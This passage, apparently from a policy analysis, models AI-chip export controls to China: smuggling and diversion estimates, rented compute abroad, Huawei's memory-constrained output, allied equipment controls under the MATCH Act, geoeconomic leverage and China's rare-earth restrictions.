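Critics who want tighter rules argue instead that the existing controls have too many gaps. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that many American lawmakers hold this view, particularly about rented computing power. Both sides therefore need to know how much computing power gets past the controls.

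### Leakage and the price gap

A ban makes a product scarce in one country and leaves it available in another, so somebody can profit by moving it. Let *L* be the number of units that leak and *t* the cost of diverting one, including the risk of getting caught. Competing intermediaries will move units until the profit is gone:

*L* ≥ 0,  *P*(home) + *t* − *P*(foreign) ≥ 0,  *L* × (*P*(home) + *t* − *P*(foreign)) = 0

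Units leak abroad until the gap between the foreign and home prices falls to the diversion cost *t*. If the gap is already smaller than *t*, nothing leaks. Under the ban without a capacity limit, the home price is 60 and the first unit to reach the foreign market would sell for almost 100. If diversion costs 20, then 10 units leak and the foreign price settles at 80. Better enforcement that raised the cost to 30 would cut leakage to 5 units, and a cost of 40 would stop it.

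If 10 units leak through a ban, foreign buyers get the same quantity as under a cap of 10, but the money goes to different people. Under the cap, the seller earns 600 on those units. Under the ban, it earns 400 by selling them at home to customers who pass them on, and the other 200 covers the intermediaries' costs and risks. Licensed sales also give the government a list of buyers. But a cap only prevents smuggling if the legal sales bring the price gap below the diversion cost *t*. If *t* were 10, a cap of 10 would leave a gap of 20, and another 5 units would leak.

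In a shortage, some of the leaked units would otherwise have gone to home buyers. With a capacity of 45 and a diversion cost of 20, about 8 units leak. The home price is 63 and the seller earns 1,950, compared with 60 and 1,600 under a ban that nobody evades.

The seller therefore benefits financially from leakage, whether or not it knows where its chips end up. This doesn't show that Nvidia tolerates smuggling. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the senators he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also testified that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia will now require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips. In the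 model, tracking raises *t*, and if a government checks the results, this increase doesn't depend on the seller's incentives.

### Estimates of diverted chips

The largest recent estimate is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they use. If each accelerator draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to one million accelerators. The January rule would have let Nvidia sell about that many legally, though the mix of models may be different.

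SemiAnalysis compares the number of accelerators that leave the factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the first has consistently been far larger. It also uses private sources. With this method, a data centre missing from the count looks the same as a smuggled shipment. The firm sells its data, so outsiders cannot check most of the count.

Its second estimate uses public trade statistics and comes to at least $11 billion of servers in 2026. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, and China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's own. Much of that gap could be ordinary servers, which companies can legally sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that a good part of it is AI hardware because the average price in some of the trade is $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server. At those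 prices and eight accelerators per server, $11 billion would buy roughly 200,000 to 250,000 accelerators.

An often quoted estimate is that 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024. If the rate of diversion stayed the same in 2026, when output is much larger, the equivalent of about 276,000 Blackwell chips would be diverted, or 4 percent of American companies' output.

| Estimate | Period | Approximate number of accelerators | How it was made |
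|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, total | up to late 2026 | 750,000 to 1 million | factory shipments compared with chips found in data centres |
| SemiAnalysis, trade data | 2026 | 200,000 to 250,000 | customs figures and average server prices |
| Projection from 2024 | 2026 | 276,000 (Blackwell equivalents) | 2024 rate applied to 2026 output |

The two figures for 2026 are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The projection relies on an assumed rate, so it can't confirm that rate. The trade figure is too high if it includes many ordinary servers, and it leaves out chips that the public statistics miss. Criminal investigations give firmer evidence about single cases but almost none about the total. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips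 abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have reached China. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Because this one customer's purchases are as large as the whole trade estimate, the investigators' findings could change the total considerably.

None of these figures shows whether leakage follows the price gap. Testing this would require several years of data on resale prices in China and on changes in enforcement.

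### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese developer can also rent accelerators in another country, which was legal in many cases before November 2026. If renting costs foreign users 4 more per unit than owning the chips, and the home price is 60, they would rent 18 units under a ban on chip exports alone, compared with the 20 they would buy without a ban. The ban would move the chips to another country but reduce the computing power available to foreign users by only 10%.

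A remote-access rule that ended the renting would make smuggling the cheapest option left. At a diversion cost of 20, smuggling would rise from zero to 10 units. Foreign users' computing power would still fall from 18 units to 10, but the government would have more smuggling to control. The rule therefore works better if border enforcement improves at the same time.

A government can also cut off rented computing power later, whereas a chip already in China is much harder to recover. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

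The rule applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores below 21,000, so the threshold equals more than 570 of them. Smaller customers can still rent, and data centres that share work over a network count as one.

When a Chinese tenant leaves a data centre, others can still use the chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some data-centre operators with Chinese customers are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. In a shortage, other customers will probably buy those chips, just as domestic buyers in the example take most of the units that the seller can no longer export.

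## Modelling the response of the restricted country

In the two-country example, a ban leaves foreign buyers with smuggled chips, rented chips or none. But China also has its own chip designers. The largest, Huawei, sells Ascend accelerators, and a ban on Nvidia's chips removes its strongest competitor. The model therefore needs to include a local rival to Nvidia.

### A ban with a local rival

Foreign demand is still *P* = 100 − 2*Q*. The exporter can make a unit for 20 and the rival for 50. If both can sell, and each behaves as a Cournot seller, their most profitable quantities satisfy

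4*q*(exporter) + 2*q*(rival) = 80
2*q*(exporter) + 4*q*(rival) = 50

The exporter sells 18.3 units and the rival 3.3. A ban makes the rival a monopolist, and its profit rises from 22 to 312.5.

| Market | Units sold | Price | Exporter's profit | Local firms' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter and rival | 21.7 | 56.7 | 672 | 22 |
| Ban, one local firm with a cost of 50 | 12.5 | 75 | 0 | 312.5 |
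| Ban, two local firms with a cost of 35 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 0 | 469 |
| Ban lifted, one local firm with a cost of 35 | 24.2 | 51.7 | 501 | 139 |

The ban cuts foreign supply by 42 percent at first. If the rival's profits attract a second local firm and both bring their costs down to 35, buyers get as many chips as before the ban.

Costs could fall that far through production experience alone. The rival sells 3.75 times as much under the ban. If its costs fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as the memory makers' did, they would be about 35 percent lower than after the same number of years with imports, or 33 instead of 50.

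Governments often tax imports to give a young industry time to learn, which economists call infant-industry protection. Here the exporter's own government provides that protection by banning exports. Lifting the ban later does not restore the old market, because the exporter now faces a competitor with a cost of 35.

### A quota that keeps the rival out

Suppose the rival does not exist yet and entering the market costs 200. With unlimited imports it would earn only 22, so a profit-seeking company would stay out, but under a ban it would enter.

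The exporting government could instead allow a quota of *K* units. The rival's best output is then (50 − 2*K*) / 4 and its profit before the entry cost is (50 − 2*K*)² / 8. At a quota of 5 this profit is 200, equal to the entry cost, so the rival gains nothing by entering. Buyers then get only the 5 imported units, compared with 12.5 under a ban. If the state pays for entry anyway, the rival makes 10 units and buyers get 15.

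| Imports allowed | Units buyers get, rival seeks profit | Units buyers get, state pays for entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 21.7 |

For a government that wants to keep foreign supply low, the best policy depends on the rival's aims. If the government doesn't know those aims, a quota of 5 gives buyers fewer units on average than a ban, as long as the chance that the state pays is below 75 percent. A quota of 4 is a mistake whatever the rival's aims, because the rival enters and buyers get its output as well as the imports.

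The rival must also believe that the quota will last. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a ban will replace the quota, it expects to earn about 256 and enters. The rival has good reason to doubt that the quota will last, because American policy has changed direction often since 2025.

China's spending resembles the last column of the table more than the middle one. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, reports that the state's main chip fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019. The government also set a target for Chinese chips to supply 70 percent of the home market by 2025. Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China is pursuing AI at every level, from chips to applications. A government with that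 aim will not give up on a chip designer when imports cut its profits.

### How oil importers adapted

Oil importers went through a similar adjustment in the 1970s. The price of crude roughly quadrupled after Arab producers cut output in October 1973, and more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution. Households could immediately drive less and use less heating, but larger savings required new equipment. The United States set fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, and power companies in many countries replaced oil with coal, gas and nuclear power. Oil companies pumped far more from Alaska and the North Sea, where production was expensive. By 1985 OPEC was selling about half as much oil as in 1979, and the price collapsed in 1986.

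Cheaper oil then ended many of the projects that high prices had encouraged. In 1982, when prices were slipping, Exxon had already abandoned a Colorado oil-shale project with a planned cost of about $5 billion. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the US Congress created in 1980 to finance substitutes for oil with public money, closed in 1986. France's state-owned power company had raised the nuclear share of the country's electricity from under a tenth in 1973 to about two thirds in 1985, and its reactors kept running. The company had already paid for them and they were cheap to operate, like the established firm's factory in Dixit's model. Cheap imports therefore discourage a project much more effectively before construction than after it.

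China has used some of the oil importers' methods. The importers built up emergency stocks, and Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, according to Epoch AI. Car makers made their cars more fuel-efficient, and Chinese developers have found ways to train good models with fewer advanced chips. But coal plants, reactors and oil wells outside OPEC already existed in 1973, whereas a Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC and the Korean memory makers has to wait for Chinese factories to learn the same processes.

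### What Chinese firms did after the controls of 2007

A 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses offers a test of the infant-industry effect. BIS's draft of the rule listed 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories, before and after 2007.

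Firms that had relied on controlled products cut the value of their imports of those products from the United States by 89.5 percent. Their imports of the products from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so they didn't replace most of the loss with imports from other countries. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their sales fell by 3.4 percent, so innovation did not fully make up for the missing goods.

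These firms correspond to the buyers in the example, and the local rivals are the Chinese companies that sold them similar goods. Those companies' patent applications in the controlled technologies rose from about 0.02 per firm each year to about 0.09, a 361 percent increase from a low base.

Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from 2014 sales because invoice records began only that year. A company that had developed a good replacement by then was more likely to appear in the sample, which would exaggerate the effect on suppliers. The result for the importing firms is stronger, though the rise in research spending is no longer statistically significant when they are compared with firms matched on size, growth and earlier research. The patent results remain significant in that comparison. BIS also considered whether a product was available elsewhere when it shortened the list, so the controlled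 products may already have been harder to replace.

Private firms account for most of the measured response, although the sample has too few state-owned firms to conclude much about them. This suggests that profit as well as state direction matters to Chinese innovators, which is a point in favour of the quota. But the study ends in 2013 and does not show whether the new patents led to products that could compete with American ones.

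Liu and colleagues also mention the blockade of the Napoleonic Wars, which kept British cotton goods out of France. The economist Réka Juhász found that it led French firms to adopt mechanised spinning, with lasting effects on industry.

### What changed after the chip controls

Bonnet and colleagues studied the four rounds of American chip controls between 2020 and 2023, using monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chipmaking machines from seven economies. They compared exports of the restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of unrestricted products to China.

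The preferred estimate is that American chip exports to China fell by 21.6 percent. This figure averages over broad customs categories that mix accelerators with ordinary chips, so accelerator exports probably fell much more. The other economies increased their exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66.2 percent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's exports rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent.

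Some of this increase would have happened without the controls, because China was already building factories. Adjusting for changes in Chinese demand for similar products shrinks the increase to about 37 percent. Some of it was stockpiling, since Chinese firms expected allied governments to restrict their own equipment sales. Customs data don't separate advanced machines from older ones, so the extra machines may have gone mostly to factories that make simple chips.

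China's chip exports in the restricted categories fell by about 18 percent relative to other products, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers were serving customers at home. The same thing happened with accelerators in 2026, when Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, September 2026).

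### Partial and complete damage

Unlike a ban on chips, controls on equipment raise the rival's costs. In the example, when a ban is in place, each increase of 4 in the rival's cost reduces supply by one unit, so a cost of 60 instead of 50 would reduce supply from 12.5 units to 10.

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) examines how "sabotage", meaning any policy that makes foreign producers less productive, affects the country that imposes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip costs 10 to make abroad and 15 at home. If the policy raises the foreign cost to 14, home buyers still import the chip and pay 4 more. If it raises the foreign cost above 15, production moves home. Buyers pay 5 more, but demand for home workers rises, which raises their wages relative to foreign wages. Other imports then become cheaper in terms of home labour. When the two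 countries' costs are close, this gain exceeds the loss from making chips less efficiently.

They then put in figures for the American chip market, where imports supply 57 percent of purchases and chips make up 0.5 percent of consumption. Partial damage to foreign chipmaking lowers American real income, but complete damage raises it. The gain shrinks when trade responds more strongly to costs, and a small improvement in foreign productivity would then raise American income more than severe damage would.

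The model leaves out learning and retaliation, and it assumes that the policy costs nothing. It also concerns chips that Americans buy from abroad, and they buy hardly any Chinese accelerators. American firms compete with Chinese firms in accelerators, so even partial damage to the Chinese firms helps the American ones. The warning against half-measures therefore applies mainly to ordinary chips.

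Researchers disagree about how much the equipment controls have slowed China. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that without the controls, the Chinese foundry SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment. Both could be right, because a chipmaker can switch to local machines quickly and still produce much less than it would have with foreign ones.

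### How much China produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Measured in H100-equivalents, which compare processing power with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, Huawei's output would be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

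Memory is the bottleneck. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) found that Huawei needed less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity to make millions of processors a month. Epoch AI estimated where the memory for this year's accelerators comes from.

| Huawei accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
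| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's accelerators depend on foreign HBM, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia makes now.

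Forecasts of this kind have been too low before. In July 2025, AI Frontiers cited testimony to Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's current estimate.

### Two readings of Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated how much power the buildings could use by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs, and used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have about eight times as much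 if Horinger were at the top of the range.

Supporters of controls can point to that gap, since China has plenty of electricity and power is not what keeps Horinger small. Most of Horinger's accelerators are Ascend 910Cs. Researchers who took apart a 910C found processors from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, so the site may be better evidence of China's past access to foreign parts than of what its own factories can make.

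A critic of the controls can point to the growth of the Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, so its computing power more than quadrupled in 14 months. Chinese developers are also placing large orders for Huawei's newer chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Without the controls, Nvidia might have won that order.

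The gap is the better guide to how much computing power China has now, and the growth figure is weak evidence about what its factories can do. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow much more slowly, reaching only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Huawei's output in 2027 will be a better test of the critic's view, when the company will have to rely mainly on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

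### Selling to a country whose rival is short of memory

In the quota example, the rival makes half a unit less for every unit imported. A rival that is short of memory does not cut back, so every imported unit adds a full unit to foreign supply. Suppose the rival wants to sell 12.5 units under a ban but has enough memory for only 4. Buyers then get 4 units at a price of 92, and the rival earns 168. If the exporter may sell 5 units, the rival still makes 4, so buyers get 9 at a price of 82 and the rival earns 128.

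Huawei is close to this case. The January rule would have allowed 800,000 to one million H200s. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so these would have about doubled what Huawei supplies in a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling with a larger figure, estimating that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

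Sales could still weaken Huawei over time by making memory factories less profitable, as cheap oil did to oil shale, but that would deter only profit-seeking investors who have not yet built, and CXMT is already expanding. The stronger argument for selling is that it would slow improvements to Huawei's software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to return to Nvidia's. Epoch AI describes how controls could close this software gap by forcing developers to use Ascend and find faults that Huawei can then fix. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so even modest sales would slow this process, whether or not the state is paying for Huawei's factories.

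## Modelling cooperation and retaliation between governments

In the examples so far, one government set the export rules for one seller, but no single government controls the whole AI chip supply chain. Dutch law covers ASML's machines, Japanese law covers Tokyo Electron's, and South Korean law covers most HBM, while China supplies nearly all the world's raw gallium. How well governments can act together depends on whether their companies' products can replace one another, as OPEC members' crude oil can, or are useful only in combination.

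### Three sellers of one product, or of three parts

Suppose three sellers have no costs and face the demand curve *P* = 100 − *Q*. If their products are substitutes, each supplies 25 units under Cournot competition and the price is 25. If they cooperate, they cut total output from 75 to 50 and the price rises to 50.

Now suppose the products are complements, so that a buyer needs one unit from each seller and *P* is the sum of the three prices. A seller that expects the other two to charge *R* between them earns *p* × (100 − *R* − *p*), which is largest when

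*p* = (100 − *R*) / 2

This is the Cournot condition with prices in place of quantities. Each seller charges 25, so the total price is 75 and buyers take 25 units. If the sellers cooperate, they lower the total price to 50 and sell 50 units. Cournot described this case in 1838 with the example of copper and zinc, which are combined to make brass.

| | Output, substitutes | Price, substitutes | Output, complements | Total price, complements |
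|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller acts alone | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| All three cooperate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One breaks the agreement | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| One stops selling | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | |

Cooperation raises joint profit from 1,875 to 2,500 in both cases, but buyers lose when the sellers' products are substitutes and gain when they are complements. A chip cartel that sought only profit could therefore benefit its customers if its members sold complements.

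The last row matters more to a coalition that wants to deny chips to a country. If one of three sellers of substitutes withdraws, the other two expand and output falls by 11 percent, whereas output falls to zero if one seller of a complement withdraws.

Embargoes are also easier to sustain when the products are complements than when they are substitutes. Suppose all three sellers refuse to supply a country. If the products are substitutes, a seller that breaks the embargo becomes the only supplier and earns 2,500, four times the 625 it earned before. A seller of complements that breaks the embargo alone earns nothing, because buyers still lack the other two parts.

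### Chipmaking machines

A chip factory needs machines for lithography, etching, deposition and inspection, so these four types of machine are complements. Within each type, machines from different makers are often substitutes. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation of lithography before EUV. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition.

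Suppose a country wants to equip 50 production lines, each with one lithography machine and one etching machine. Dutch and Japanese companies make lithography machines, American and Japanese companies make etching machines, and each company can expand production. If only the United States bans sales, Japanese companies supply all 50 etching machines. If the United States and the Netherlands both ban sales, Japanese companies supply all 100 machines. A ban works only when Japan joins the United States or the Netherlands, because the country then cannot buy one of the two types of machine.

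Although two governments would be enough in theory, all three matter in practice because a country missing only one kind of machine can concentrate its money and engineers on replacing it. Controls also cover only some machine models and some customers, so each step still has gaps that another country's companies can fill. EUV is the exception, since the Dutch government can close off that step by itself.

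The rise in European and Japanese equipment exports that Bonnet and colleagues measured after the American controls is consistent with this account. If the missing American machines had been irreplaceable, Chinese factories would have had less use for Dutch ones. Some of the increase was stockpiling, but a company has little reason to stockpile lithography machines unless it expects to have the other equipment needed to use them.

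### Allied alignment and the MATCH Act

Japan and the Netherlands introduced export licensing for advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, under American pressure. In 2025, the Trump administration negotiated with the two governments to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines at Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for today.

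The US Congress is now considering a more forceful approach. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, covers machines that China and other listed countries do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. That is close to the definition of a chokepoint. It always includes DUV immersion machines and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, so it would affect the HBM that limits Huawei's output. Under the version introduced in April 2026:

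- American agencies would have 60 days to list the machines and the Chinese factories concerned.
- Allied governments would have 150 days to ban the same sales and to refuse licences for servicing, with one possible extension of up to 90 days.
- If an ally did not act, the United States would claim jurisdiction over that country's machines, or restrict the use of the American components in them.
- The agencies could lift these rules for an ally that complied, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that it had weakened its own controls.

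The act would expire after five years. It exempts existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, which spares Samsung and SK Hynix and gives South Korea less reason to object.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets of the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling his support "a significant endorsement".

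The Dutch government opposes the bill. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also said ASML might be unable to do any business in China. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports similar objections from the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. Jetten announced on 4 December that he would appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

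ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The loss could be smaller because ASML expects to be short of capacity and could sell some of the machines to other customers, as the seller with full factories does when a ban closes its foreign market. But the shortage may be mostly in EUV machines, which China already cannot buy, so other customers may not want the machines China would have bought. They also could not replace the revenue from servicing machines in Chinese factories.

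### How a government turns trade into leverage

To get allies to give up business, the MATCH Act would threaten something else they value. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this kind of threat. Its model starts with a firm that receives goods on credit and might not pay. A supplier can recover only part of an unpaid bill, so its main protection is threatening never to sell to that firm again.

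Suppose a firm buys from suppliers *j* and *k*. Let *px* be the value of an order, θ the share of an unpaid bill that the supplier cannot recover, β the weight the firm puts on the future, and ν the value of its future business with the suppliers it still has. If the two suppliers act separately, the firm pays *j* only if

θ*ⱼ* *pⱼ xⱼ* ≤ β [ν(*j*, *k*) − ν(*k*)]

and a matching condition holds for *k*. The firm must also have no reason to cheat both at once. If the suppliers agree that cheating one means losing both, only this last condition remains:

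θ*ⱼ* *pⱼ xⱼ* + θ*ₖ* *pₖ xₖ* ≤ β ν(*j*, *k*)

For example, suppose the suppliers can recover nothing if the firm doesn't pay, and the firm's future business is worth 100 with both of them and 60 with either one. Acting separately, each can safely deliver goods worth 40, or 80 in total. With a joint threat they can deliver 100 in total, in any mix. The firm benefits because it can buy more on credit. A government that can coordinate such threats across many companies can therefore demand something in return. Clayton and colleagues call such a country a hegemon. Its demands might include higher prices, political concessions or an end to purchases from a rival.

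They prove that a hegemon never does worse by joining every threat it can. How much it gains depends on how useful each input is without the others. If the firm in the example could produce nothing with only one supplier, each supplier could threaten a loss of 100 on its own, and joining the threats would add nothing. Joint threats over accelerators and HBM would therefore add less than joint threats over accelerators and access to dollar payments, because a country without accelerators has little use for HBM.

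The target can always refuse. In the basic model, refusing means only that it loses the benefit of the joint threat. In an extension, the hegemon also cuts it off from supplies, and the most costly demand *D* that the target will accept is then

*D* = *V*(with supplies) − *V*(cut off)

If these values are 100 and 60, the target accepts a demand that costs it 39 and refuses one that costs it 41.

If the Netherlands complied with the MATCH Act, ASML would lose Chinese business and the Dutch government would suffer politically for taking orders from Washington. If it refused, the United States could restrict components, which could do a lot of damage because ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops light sources for its machines in San Diego. Given these consequences, the Dutch government would probably comply while objecting publicly, so its objections are weak evidence of what it would do.

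A demand can also benefit the hegemon more than it harms the target. When the United States pressed European governments and companies to drop Huawei's telecoms equipment, each customer that left made Huawei's technology less attractive to others, including some that Washington could not pressure. Accelerators are similar, because developers prefer chips whose software many others already use.

### Why the last few percent matter most

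In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same three economists argue that controlling 95 percent of an input gives far more power than controlling 85 percent. A standard formula for imperfect substitutes shows why. Suppose a buyer loses the suppliers that made up a share *s* of its spending on an input. If the remaining suppliers can expand at unchanged prices, the cost of the input is multiplied by

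(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's.

| Share the hegemon controls | Cost multiple if σ = 2 | Cost multiple if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |

With σ = 2, raising the share from 85 to 95 percent triples the cost multiple but increases the squared share, which is used in the HHI, by only a quarter. The economist Albert Hirschman devised that index in the 1940s to measure the power of nations, but it misses most of this effect.

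The formula also shows why even a small alternative helps the target so much. When an alternative supplier's share grows from 1 to 10 percent, the cost multiple falls from 100 to 10. Clayton and colleagues give the example of Russia, which built its own payment system after 2014 and connected to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

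This depends on the alternative supplier being able to expand, and Huawei currently can't because it is short of memory. Even if it started exporting accelerators, it would offer other countries little protection against an American threat to cut off their supply.

Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own use of threats. If it is unpredictable, other countries will pay to build alternatives, and its power will shrink. The MATCH Act follows this advice only in part. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it would put into law controls that an administration can now change at will. This would make American policy more predictable but would also commit the United States to pressing its allies harder.

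They also had language models read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports to see how firms responded to pressure. Most Western firms reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. This is consistent with the rise in European and Japanese equipment exports, since a company can stop selling the listed machines and sell more of the others.

### China's minerals

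China has chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into high-performance magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chipmaking machines also need these magnets.

| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
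| April 2025 | Licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, some processing technology, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the October controls and of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| November 2026 | Extensions of the two suspensions to 10 and 27 January 2027 |

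The suspensions followed a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump in South Korea, and China extended the first one while negotiating a longer trade deal, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force. A ban on sales to American military users also remains, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In February 2026, China also put restrictions on a number of Japanese companies, citing Japan's "remilitarization" rather than chips. China could use the same tool to put pressure on Japan over equipment controls, which need Japan's cooperation more than any other country's.

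The April 2025 rules forced some carmakers to cut or suspend production within months, Enlit World reports, citing the IEA. The IEA also estimated that if China fully enforced the October rules, $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk. That is the value of the goods that depend on these materials, so it is an upper limit on losses, not a forecast.

Prices have also diverged. The IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Chipmakers can afford gallium even at five times the price, because they need so little of it. The carmakers' stoppages are better evidence of China's leverage, because a lack of parts caused them.

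High prices also attract new suppliers. The Greek company Metlen plans to make 50 tonnes of gallium a year by 2028, which it says would cover current European demand. But Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that European customers have been reluctant to sign long contracts. An American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output, and a Japanese chemical company has agreed to take up to 16 percent, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. A buyer that pays extra for a second source weakens China's threat for everyone, so each buyer would prefer that someone else paid.

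### A truce between two hostage-takers

When both sides have a chokepoint, each can deter the other. Suppose a government gains 10 a year from its own export controls and loses 30 a year from the other side's. If both impose controls, each loses 20 a year. Now suppose that the other side would respond to new controls a year later with permanent controls of its own. Holding back is then the better choice if

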